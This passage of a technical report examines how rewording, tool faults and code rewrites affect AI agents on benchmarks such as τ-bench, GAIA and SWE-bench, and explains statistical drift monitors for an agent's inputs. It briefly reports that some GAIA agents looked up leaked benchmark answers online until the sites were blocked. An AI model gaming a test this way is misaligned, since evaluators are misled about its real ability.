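| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| First-ranked agent on GAIA | GAIA | 68.5% | about 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Even the agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA would drop from 68.5% to about 52% if a hurried user wrote the questions. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score means much less, because the model already fails four tasks in five and has little room to drop.

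Rewording generally hurts agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An earlier edition of the dashboard shows the same pattern, with scores from 0.60 to 0.94 for 12 agents in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* and from 0.74 to 1.00 for 13 agents in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording has less effect on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, which can change its later steps.

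There are also more mundane explanations. On τ-bench, the task instruction goes to the simulated customer, so the agent sees the new wording only through what that customer writes. On GAIA, some agents found copies of the benchmark online, with answers, until Princeton blocked the common sites. A reworded question is harder to match with such a copy, so part of the loss in the earlier edition may have come from agents finding fewer leaked answers.

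### Few runs and mild faults

The scores for individual models are given to three decimal places but are less precise than that. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% on τ-bench matches 47 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (26 tasks, five runs each). With 41 successes in 78 runs after rewording, its rewording score would be 0.872 (41/47), as reported. The newest τ-bench results therefore seem to use three runs per task, and GPT-5.2's loss from rewording would be six runs.

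If all the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree, so the comparison is more precise than this estimate implies, but probably not precise enough to show that GPT-5.5 is less sensitive than GPT-5.2.

Because scores are capped at 1, noise can push them below 1 but never above it. Even an agent unaffected by wording would therefore average slightly under 1. However, the fault scores have the same cap and similar noise, and their median is 1.00, so noise is a poor explanation for a median of 0.87.

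The comparison between rewording and faults has a more serious weakness, which is that the faults were rare. The test program disturbed 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it also retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if every retry fails:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

At 2.1% per call, only 19% of ten-call runs contain at least one visible error, whereas every run in the rewording test starts from a reworded task. A harsher fault test could well reverse the order, so the result doesn't show that agents generally handle broken tools better than new phrasing.

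Rabanser and colleagues reworded the user's request, not the system prompt. Real customers write in fragments and make typing errors, so a 90% success rate measured on live traffic already includes the loss from varied wording. If the shop instead measured the 90% on tidy test cases written by staff, a score of 0.87 would mean a live rate of about 78%, or 1,566 successes a day instead of 1,800.

The format test is closer to an operator's edit because it renames the parameters in the tool definitions. On τ-bench, rewording did not reduce GPT-5.5's successes, but new formats reduced them by about 8%, which is five runs if the benchmark again used 78 runs. That is too few for a firm conclusion, but it gives the shop a reason not to assume that renaming a tool parameter is harmless.

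### Changed answers instead of lost accuracy

A ratio of success rates measures only the net loss. If a rewording makes ten tasks fail and fixes ten others, the ratio is 1, although the result changed on 20 tasks. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) measured such changes directly, as the share of questions on which an agent's final answer differs from its answer to the original wording.

*AgentDiff* tested ten models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that draw on several documents. The models used either step-by-step reasoning alone or a loop of thoughts, actions and observations. The paper calls paraphrases and synonyms "meaning-bearing" edits because they change the words that carry the content, although these edits were meant to keep the correct answer the same. Its "presentation" edits reordered sentences, changed the layout or added an irrelevant sentence. Across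 68 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the study used 1,530 questions and about 11,150 edited versions.

After Zhang and Guo matched the edits by size, changes to wording altered the answer more often than changes to presentation, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Wording changes had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations. Zhang and Guo compared each edited version with a single run of the original, so some answers would have changed without any edit. But that noise affects both kinds of edit, so most of it should cancel out in the difference.

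The average depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, the gap is 11.1 points over 48 combinations, so the 20 Qwen combinations must average about 40 points. A Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters also generated the paraphrases and synonyms, and one with 7 billion checked that each rewrite kept the question's meaning.

Presentation edits, by contrast, followed fixed rules, and a program confirmed that they kept every number, unit and question word. Only in the wording edits could the small model change the task by dropping a condition from a question, if the checker missed it. The 19.7-point gap therefore probably overstates pure sensitivity. Most of the models tested were also small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, although the tests included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

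Zhang and Guo then tested an eleventh model, with 14 billion parameters, on new questions. The gap was 10.0 points in the settings where they had predicted one (capable models on tasks within their ability) and −1.4 points in the others. After a change of wording, the model usually took the same first action as in the original run. From the second step onwards, its reasoning was 5.6 to 10.5 points less similar to that run than it was after a change of presentation. The shop's agent would probably diverge in the same way, after the order lookup.

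This ordering is compatible with Liu and Chu's measurements, even though changes to spacing, punctuation and letter case moved the hidden states further than synonyms did. Synonyms may move the states less but more often in a direction that changes the choice. Faulty rewrites could also account for some of the difference.

### Code agents with 20 runs on each side

Mahmud and colleagues separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run noise more carefully. Their agents receive a description of a software bug and must repair the program so that its tests pass. The researchers keep the description fixed and rewrite the code that the agent reads through its tools. This changes the environment rather than the operator's or user's prompt, but the rewritten code still enters the text that the model processes.

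The 14 kinds of rewrite don't change the program's behaviour. Some swap the two branches of a condition or rename a variable, and others add code that never runs. To check this, the researchers applied each kind to three projects with 42,971 tests in total, and no test result changed.

The experiment used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, four models, and two scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent). For each task, every agent made 20 attempts with the original code and one attempt with each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 attempts. Using a new version for each attempt is more efficient than repeating a few versions, because every run samples both the variation between versions and the agent's randomness.

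The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In six, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in 16. The drop averaged 2.2 points across all 16 combinations, and the largest was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro.

No model was consistently robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with the simpler scaffold and 5.5 with the other, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5, respectively. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's published sensitivity holds for a different agent.

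Three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. Twenty runs on each side can detect only differences of roughly 25 points or more in a single task, so this doesn't establish that the three tasks are fragile. Of the 432 single-task comparisons, 14 had an interval that excluded zero, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance at a 5% error rate. The averages are better evidence than any list of sensitive tasks, though their intervals apply only to these 54 tasks.

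Some of the rewrites also changed more than style. Two kinds put words from the bug description in code that never runs, so a keyword search finds a decoy. Such a decoy is more like a misleading help page than a synonym. One agent checked the project's history, noticed that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and reverted that change before starting the repair. On the other hand, Mahmud and colleagues chose the rewrites at random, and someone who searched for harmful ones could do more damage.

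The agents' behaviour changed more than their success rates did. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of successful attempts rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. With the simpler scaffold, Opus 4.5 took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten code but produced more than twice as much text per step. Its success rate on that benchmark fell by only 1.8 points, so a monitor that tracked only success rate would have missed most of the change.

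A single run of each version would also have missed the typical drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, where identical agents' success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs.

The effects are also small compared with those of changing the scaffold, the software around the model. With the model and tasks fixed, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by up to 28 points. If the shop replaces its scaffold and edits the wording in the same release, the scaffold will probably account for most of any change.

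### Edits to the operator's own prompt

Few agent studies vary only the operator's instructions. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) compares 12 prompts for a coding agent and reports success rates between 4% and 10%. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the best and worst prompts are three tasks apart. One agent that ran three times with the same prompt solved three, four and three tasks. The prompts also differ in content (one asks for defensive programming, another supplies a checklist), so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

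Zhu's workshop study of prompt-level drift, the source of the earlier example of a judge with three scoring prompts, found a larger effect from changing the *output contract*, the part of a prompt that states the exact form of the answer. With a less explicit contract, format failures rose from 8 of 48 outputs (17%) to 34 of 48 (71%). If the outputs were independent, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 38 to 71 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

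Still, 48 outputs for each version of one contract cannot show how often prompt edits cause this kind of failure. The edit also removed some guidance about the required form, so it changed more than the wording. The shop could easily make a similar edit. If its prompt requires the refund amount as a bare number and someone shortens that to "state the amount clearly", the agent may write "39 euros", and the refund program may reject it.

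### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A model may answer one wording with "Paris" and another with "The capital is Paris", and a program that accepts only "Paris" will reject the second answer. Scoring by the probability of a particular answer text has a similar problem, because the model may assign its probability to another correct phrasing. In their tests, scores from a judge model varied much less between prompts, and the ranking of models became more stable.

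The objection applies to GAIA, where a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one after only light clean-up. If a hurried rewording leaves out a request for two decimal places, the agent can find the right value and still fail. This would fit the larger losses on GAIA.

The answer-matching explanation applies much less to τ-bench, which compares the final state of the database, or to the code agents, whose repairs must pass software tests. A polite phrase around the answer makes no difference to either. In the earlier τ-bench edition, five of the 13 agents still scored below 0.90 for rewording, so answer matching does not explain all of the effect, at least in older models. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, so it is unclear whether much of the effect remains on such tasks in the newest models.

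Paraphrases that alter the task are harder to rule out. The studies differ greatly in how strictly they checked for this:

| Study | Check that the task stayed the same | Scoring | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Guo | A model with 7 billion parameters compares the questions | Comparison with the agent's own first answer | 19.7 points more changed answers than from presentation edits |
| Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-4o receives an instruction to preserve the meaning; a filter removes very short rewrites | Exact match (GAIA), database state (τ-bench) | Median score of 0.87 |
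| Mahmud and colleagues | 42,971 software tests | Software tests | Average drop of 2.2 points |

The smallest effect comes from the study with the strictest check, as we would expect if the objection were right. But the three effects are on different scales, and Mahmud and colleagues did not change the request itself, so the pattern is only suggestive.

A faulty paraphrase can also hide sensitivity. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, which saves the agent a step. If the agent succeeds more often on that version, the gain can offset a real loss elsewhere.

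The objection matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model understands language. An operator has to care about some of these supposed artefacts anyway. If a program reads the agent's output, a correct answer in the wrong form is still a failure. And if someone at the shop shortens "within 30 days of delivery" to "within 30 days", thinking the meaning is unchanged, the agent may count from the order date and refuse a customer who is still entitled to a refund.

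## How do statistical monitors detect a shift in the inputs?

The standard tool for detecting input drift is a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution.

Banks monitor inputs because the outcomes arrive too late. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a bank may have to wait 12 months to find out which borrowers default. Until then, it can check whether its current applicants resemble the ones it used to build its scoring model. The shop has a similar problem, since nobody works out the correct result for 2,000 requests a day.

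### From traffic to an alarm

Someone has to make five choices before a monitor can raise an alarm:

- **Reference sample.** This could be the 60,000 requests from a month in which staff checked the agent's work and were satisfied. A fixed reference reveals slow changes because the differences add up. If the shop compares each day with the day before, a refund share that creeps up by a tenth of a point a day will look like chance every time, although it gains three points in a month.
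- **Representation.** The monitor needs something it can compare, such as the type of request, the length of the message or a vector that represents its meaning.
- **Window.** This is the set of recent requests that the monitor compares with the reference. If customers' habits change at noon, about half of that day's window still comes from the old period, so the difference looks half as large. A one-hour window reacts faster but holds only about 83 requests.
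- **Statistic.** A formula turns the difference between the two samples into one number.
- **Threshold.** Above this value, someone at the shop gets an alert.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the same statistic can lead to opposite conclusions with a different reference or threshold. They reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that tools automate much of the measuring and alerting, while people still do much of the configuration. There is little evidence on how well the monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation and only nine tested monitoring in live production.

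According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools for language models now generally use the population stability index for categorical data and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous data.

### Shares of categories

Suppose the shop sorts requests into order tracking, questions about past orders, and refunds. In the reference month, their shares were 50%, 30% and 20%. Yesterday's 2,000 requests split into 800, 600 and 600, or 40%, 30% and 30%.

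The *population stability index* (PSI) compares each category's reference share $q_j$ with its new share $P_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

For the shop, order tracking contributes $-0.10 \times \ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022$, refunds contribute $0.10 \times \ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041$, and the unchanged category contributes nothing, for a total of 0.063. Customarily, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. The shop's shift is not substantial under either version.

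The *chi-square test* compares the observed counts $O_j$ with the counts $E_j$ that the reference shares would lead us to expect, here 1,000, 600 and 400:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_j \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j} = \frac{200^2}{1000} + 0 + \frac{200^2}{400} = 140.$$

If the shares had not changed, a statistic with three categories would exceed 5.99 on only 5% of days and would practically never reach 140. This calculation treats the reference shares as exact. If they came from a sample of only 2,000 requests, the two-sample version of the test would give 62, still far above 5.99.

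### Effect size against significance

To see why the two results disagree, write the chi-square statistic in terms of shares, with $n$ for the number of new requests:

$$\chi^2 = n \sum_j \frac{(P_j - q_j)^2}{q_j}.$$

The sum is 0.07 for the shop, however many requests it receives. For small changes, $\ln(P_j/q_j)$ is close to $(P_j - q_j)/q_j$, so the PSI is close to this sum, and chi-square is roughly $n$ times the PSI. The PSI therefore measures the size of a change (its effect size), while chi-square measures the strength of the evidence that anything changed (its significance).

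| New requests, split 40/30/30 | PSI | Chi-square | Above 5.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 3.5 | No |
| 200 | 0.063 | 14 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.063 | 140 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.063 | 1,400 | Yes |

With very large samples, a significance test raises alarms about trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would act on such a change. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed.)

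The PSI's fixed limits are unreliable with small samples. If the shop looked at only 50 requests, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 100 requests in 20 equally common categories, it would average about 0.19 by chance alone.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to calculate a threshold that fits the sample. The shop would draw 2,000 simulated requests from the reference shares, compute the PSI, repeat this many times, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. Here the threshold is about 0.003, so 0.063 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. But this turns the PSI into another significance test, and the shop still has to decide whether the change is large enough to matter.

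In the earlier example, the agent succeeded on 95% of simple lookups and 70% of refunds. If refunds grow from 20% to 30% of requests, the success rate falls from 90% to $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 87.5\%$, which means 50 more failures a day. A PSI limit of 0.1 would not flag this shift.

Other measures of effect size can lead to a different decision. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose one that averages the standardised change in each category, weighted by the category's reference share, and suggest treating values above 0.1 as important. The shop's shift scores 0.15, so it would count as important.

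The shop could set a better threshold by deciding how many extra failures a day are worth someone's attention. Each percentage point that moves from lookups to refunds adds about five failures a day, so if the shop chooses 20, the alarm should go off when the refund share rises by four points.

Neither the PSI nor chi-square can detect a change inside a category. If customers stop writing about cracked kettles and start writing about late parcels, the share of messages in the refund category may stay the same. The PSI also becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the two samples. Operators can avoid this by merging rare categories or adding a small number to every count.

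### Continuous measures

For a number such as message length, the shop could sort values into bins and use the PSI, but the result would depend on the bins. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) needs none. It compares the two cumulative distributions, where $F(z)$ is the share of messages with a length of at most $z$, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \sup_z |F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|.$$

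If 60% of the reference messages had at most 40 words and only 52% of the new ones do, $D$ is at least 0.08. For samples of size $n$ and $m$, the 5% threshold is about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$. With 2,000 messages on each side, the threshold is about 0.043, so the test raises an alarm.

The KS test is weak at detecting changes in the tails. Suppose 1% of customers start pasting entire email threads into the chat, and these are the messages the agent is most likely to mishandle. No point on the cumulative curve can move by more than 0.01, and a gap that size would cross the test's threshold only with about 37,000 messages in each sample.

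$D$ is also poorly suited to categories without a natural order, as du Pisanie and colleagues note for loan application channels. If two categories gain five percentage points each and two others lose five each, $D$ can be 0.05 or 0.10, depending on the order of the categories.

### Thirty tests at once

The KS test handles one measure at a time, so a shop that tracks many measures has to run many tests. If it runs 30 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

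$$1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.785,$$

or about 79%. On average, the shop would get 1.5 false alarms a day.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 30 tests then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below $0.05/30 = 0.0017$, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily, as tests of length in words and length in characters do.

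The Bonferroni correction only slightly reduces a monitor's ability to detect real changes when it has plenty of data. For the shop's three categories, the chi-square threshold rises from 5.99 to 12.8, and yesterday's value was 140. With a small sample, the monitor would miss more real changes, because many would produce values between the two thresholds.

### Comparing vectors

An *embedding* is a vector, often with hundreds of numbers, that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The shop could run a KS test on each of those numbers, but a set of separate tests can miss changes in how the numbers occur together. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole vectors. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) restates the definition:

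$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q} f(y) \big).$$

Here $f$ is any function from a certain family with a size of at most 1, so MMD is the largest difference in averages that any such function can produce. In practice, nobody searches for this function. A *kernel* $k(x,y)$ scores the similarity of two vectors, for example with $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma}$, and the squared discrepancy reduces to three averages:

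$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The first average covers all pairs of different texts within the reference sample, the second covers the same kind of pairs within the new sample, and the third covers all pairs with one text from each sample. If these averages are 0.42, 0.45 and 0.40, the result is 0.42 + 0.45 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.07. It is positive because, on average, the texts within each sample resemble each other more than they resemble the texts in the other sample.

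The shop uses a *permutation test* to find out whether 0.07 could be due to chance. It shuffles all the texts together, splits them into two groups and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this 1,000 times and counts how many shuffles gave 0.07 or more. If only three did, the p-value is about 0.004.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so two samples of 2,000 texts each contain about 8 million pairs. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) reduces the computation with an approximation that uses a small set of representative points instead of the full table of similarities.

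With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can in principle detect any shift, but it responds weakly when few texts are affected. If a share $\varepsilon$ of requests moves to a new topic and the rest stay the same, $\text{MMD}^2$ is $\varepsilon^2$ times the value it would have if every request had moved. For example, if 10% of requests move, $\text{MMD}^2$ is 1% of that value.

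### A classifier as a test

The *classifier two-sample test* turns the comparison into a guessing game. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives five steps, which the shop could follow with 2,000 requests from March and 2,000 from June:

1. Label the March requests 0 and the June requests 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a classifier on the training half to predict the month.
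4. Measure its accuracy on the test half.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the months don't differ, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n_{\text{test}})$. With 2,000 test requests, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, and an accuracy above 51.8% is significant at the 5% level.

If the only difference is the shift from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the best strategy is to guess March for order tracking and June for refunds, which is right 55% of the time. A manager can interpret an accuracy of 55% more easily than an MMD of 0.07, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) lists such readable units among the test's advantages.

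The test uses its data less efficiently than a direct comparison. An accuracy of 55% would occur by chance about four times in a million, while the chi-square value of 62 for the same 4,000 requests would occur about three times in 100 trillion. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes this to training on part of the sample and to counting right and wrong guesses, which is a coarse measure. The method is therefore a poor choice for small samples. The shop also has to remove dates and order numbers first, because a classifier could distinguish June requests from March requests by those alone.

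*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses nearest neighbours to detect a shift without training. It pools the reference sample with the new one and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. If the two samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, about half of the reference points should. The method was tested on synthetic data and on detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models, so its performance on a stream of customer requests is unknown.

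| Test | Data | Shifts it detects poorly |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Shares of categories | Changes inside a category; modest changes of mix, with the customary limits |
| Chi-square | Counts of categories | Changes inside a category; changes in very rare categories |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One ordered measure | Changes in the tails; changes in how several measures combine |
| MMD | Vectors | New topics with a small share of the traffic |
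| Classifier test | Anything a classifier can read | Most shifts in small samples |

### What "Failing Loudly" found

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) is the most cited comparison of these methods. It treats the representation and the test as separate choices and compares many combinations of them on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10).

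The simulated shifts included added noise, rotated or enlarged images, images altered to fool a classifier, and the removal of some images of one class. The researchers varied the strength of most shifts and the share of affected images (10%, 50% or 100%), and gave the monitors between 10 and 10,000 new images. Every test used a 5% significance level, with a Bonferroni correction when there were several tests.

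One representation was the output of an ordinary image classifier trained on the old data. For each image, the classifier outputs a probability for each of the ten classes, and a KS test compares the old and new distributions of each probability. Other representations included the raw pixels and the output of an untrained neural network that compresses images.

| Representation and test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
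|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained compression network, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Most likely class only, chi-square | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The figures are the shares of simulated shifts that each method detected. Testing the class probabilities detected the most shifts at nearly every sample size. The researchers were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. The classifier test did badly with 100 images or fewer but caught up with larger samples, which fits its need for more data.

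*Failing Loudly* also shows how much less a monitor detects when it keeps only the most likely class instead of all the class probabilities. At the shop, if customers describe a new kind of problem and the sorting program becomes less certain that their messages are refund requests, its probabilities will change before the share of requests in each category does.

Even the best method missed a fifth of the shifts with 10,000 images. Many of the missed shifts were very slight, and the weakest noise, which went undetected 90% of the time, did not harm the classifier. Removing images from one class is the simulated shift most like the shop's change of mix. The best method detected it in 40% of cases with 1,000 images and in 70% with 10,000. These rates are less worrying because some of the cases removed only a tenth of one digit's images, which lowers that digit's share from 10% to about 9%.

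A significant result was also weak evidence that a shift was harmful. The monitors found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The difference came mainly from the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. With another dataset, the monitors correctly detected that the old and new photographs showed objects from opposite sides, but the classifier recognised the objects equally well from both.

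To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers took the images that the classifier test had most confidently identified as new, got correct labels for a few, and checked the main model's answers on those. Someone at the shop could easily do the same by reading the 20 requests that look most typical of this week and least typical of March, and checking how the agent handled them.

The study covers only images and leaves text and streams of correlated data to future work, so its ranking of methods may not apply to customer messages. Its advice to reduce the data to a few meaningful numbers before testing is more likely to apply, and most monitors for text already do this.

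### Monitoring free text

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the monitoring company Fiddler AI, where most of the researchers worked, had run for 18 months. The system divides the embeddings of the reference texts into $k$ clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places $k$ centres so that each embedding lies close to one of them. The share of texts in each cluster gives a reference histogram. The system assigns each new text to the nearest of these fixed centres and compares the resulting histogram with the reference.

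The comparison uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. Unlike the PSI, it stays finite when a cluster is empty.

In tests on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, adding clusters made the system more sensitive, but going beyond six to ten helped little. Embeddings from language models and from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder responded well to changes of topic, while Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, did poorly. Each cluster also needs enough texts. With ten clusters, the shop would have about 200 requests per cluster each day, so a cluster's share would vary noticeably by chance.

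One customer used the system to monitor the search bar of an online design platform. The system compared 1.3 million new queries with a reference set of 500,000, using daily windows over two and a half months. In the fifth week, the drift value rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The customers' habits had not changed; someone had altered how the data pipeline processed such queries. The monitor succeeded here, but a single case reported by the vendor is not enough to establish how often such alarms lead to a useful finding.

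Fixed clusters can miss a new topic. If the shop starts selling insurance, the system has to assign questions about it to existing clusters. The monitor raises an alarm if most of these questions go into one cluster, such as the one for warranty questions, but not if they spread across the clusters in proportion to each cluster's previous share.

The embedding model has to stay the same as well. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) notes that systems built on embeddings typically assume the embeddings will remain stable when the model that produces them is updated. If the shop switches to a new embedding model, it has to embed the reference sample again, or every request will seem to have shifted.

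Newer systems often replace unnamed clusters with named labels. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system that monitors an assistant in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose messages the developers are not allowed to read. A language model inside the protected system labels each request on 17 dimensions, such as intent, formality, urgency and expected length of the output. Software adds four more, including the language and the word count. Only the labels leave the protected system, and a program adds them up every day.

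For each dimension, the monitor computes the Jensen–Shannon distance $d$ (the square root of the divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) between the live shares $P$ and the shares $O$ in the team's test set. It then compares this with the average distance after randomly reassigning the test set's shares to the categories:

$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(P,O)}{\text{average of } d(P, \text{shuffled } O)}\right).$$

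A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the test set is no closer to live traffic than the average random reshuffle. Suppose the shop's test set still has the old 50/30/20 mix while live traffic is at 40/30/30. The distance is 0.106 and the average over all reshuffles is 0.163, so the score is 0.35. Levit and colleagues call any score below a third bad, which puts this one near the bottom of their middle band. However, the PSI for the same two mixes indicates no substantial change.

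If live traffic is split equally among three categories, every reshuffle of the test set is equally far from it, so the score is 0 even for a test set split 34%, 33% and 33%. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a problem on any dimension where live traffic is spread evenly.

Levit and colleagues found a large mismatch in their own tests. Their hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.28 overall for its match to a week of traffic from April 2026. A synthetic set scored 0.92, as expected, because they had built it to follow the shares of each kind of request in the live traffic. The assistant's accuracy rating was 3.71 out of 5 on the synthetic set, compared with 4.29 on the hand-made one. The hand-made set had probably made the assistant look better than it was, though the synthetic requests may also differ from the hand-made ones in ways that the labels don't capture.

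They also checked which dimensions were related to users' ratings. In 5,293 rated conversations, only seven dimensions reliably helped to predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, among them sentiment, intent and word count. The gains were small, but checking dimensions against ratings is a sensible way to shorten a long list of monitors. Named labels add a new dependency, because a change to the labelling model can alter the share of each label even when what customers write stays the same.

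### Monitoring day after day

A monitor that runs every day has to decide when to stop and raise an alarm. Xie writes the alarm time as the first moment at which a statistic $W_t$, computed from everything observed so far, exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\}.$$

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer *detection delay*, the time between the change and the alarm. For example, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and the alarm came at around step 500 on average. That monitor estimated the model's error rate from a few human labels and another model's predictions, which is harder than counting requests.

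Small, lasting changes are where separate daily tests perform worst, because each test starts from nothing and ignores yesterday's near miss. The cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which goes back to work by Page in 1954, carries the evidence forward:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is today's value, $\mu_0$ is the normal level and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum grows when values are above $\mu_0 + k$ and falls when they are below it, but never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit $h$.

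The shop normally gets 400 refund requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 18. A common choice is half a standard deviation for $k$ (9 requests) and five standard deviations for $h$ (89 requests). If the refund share rises from 20% to 21%, the daily count averages 420, and the sum grows by about 11 a day and passes 89 on the ninth day.

With these settings, and if the days are independent, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years. A separate test on each day's count, with a threshold that makes false alarms equally rare, would take 39 days on average to detect the same rise. If the share jumped to 30%, both methods would raise an alarm on the first day. This CUSUM only detects increases, so the shop would need a second one to detect decreases.

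CUSUM requires a known normal level and a rough idea of the change to look for. An *adaptive window* needs neither. ADWIN, a widely used version, keeps a growing list of recent values, such as 1 for each refund request and 0 for any other. After each new value, it tries different ways to cut the list into an older and a newer part, and it discards the older part if the two averages differ by more than

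$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the lengths of the two parts, $n$ is the total and $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The window is long while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

With 10,000 earlier requests and $\delta = 0.05$, ADWIN would detect a jump from 20% to 30% after about 730 new requests, or nine hours. It is much slower with small changes. Even with a year of earlier data, it would take about seven weeks to detect a rise from 20% to 21%, compared with nine days for CUSUM. The formula guards against false alarms at every possible cut, which makes detection slower.

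Once ADWIN has discarded the old values, the new refund share becomes the baseline, and ADWIN measures a second small rise from there. The shop should therefore also keep the fixed reference sample from its accepted month and compare each new window with it.

Testing every day brings back the problem of false alarms, because the Bonferroni correction only accounts for the 30 tests run on a single day. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the shop would investigate false alarms on about 18 days a year. Some tests stay valid however often someone checks the results, but with an ordinary daily test, the shop has to choose its error rate based on how many false alarms it can tolerate in a year.

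## What does an input monitor miss, and when does it alarm for nothing?

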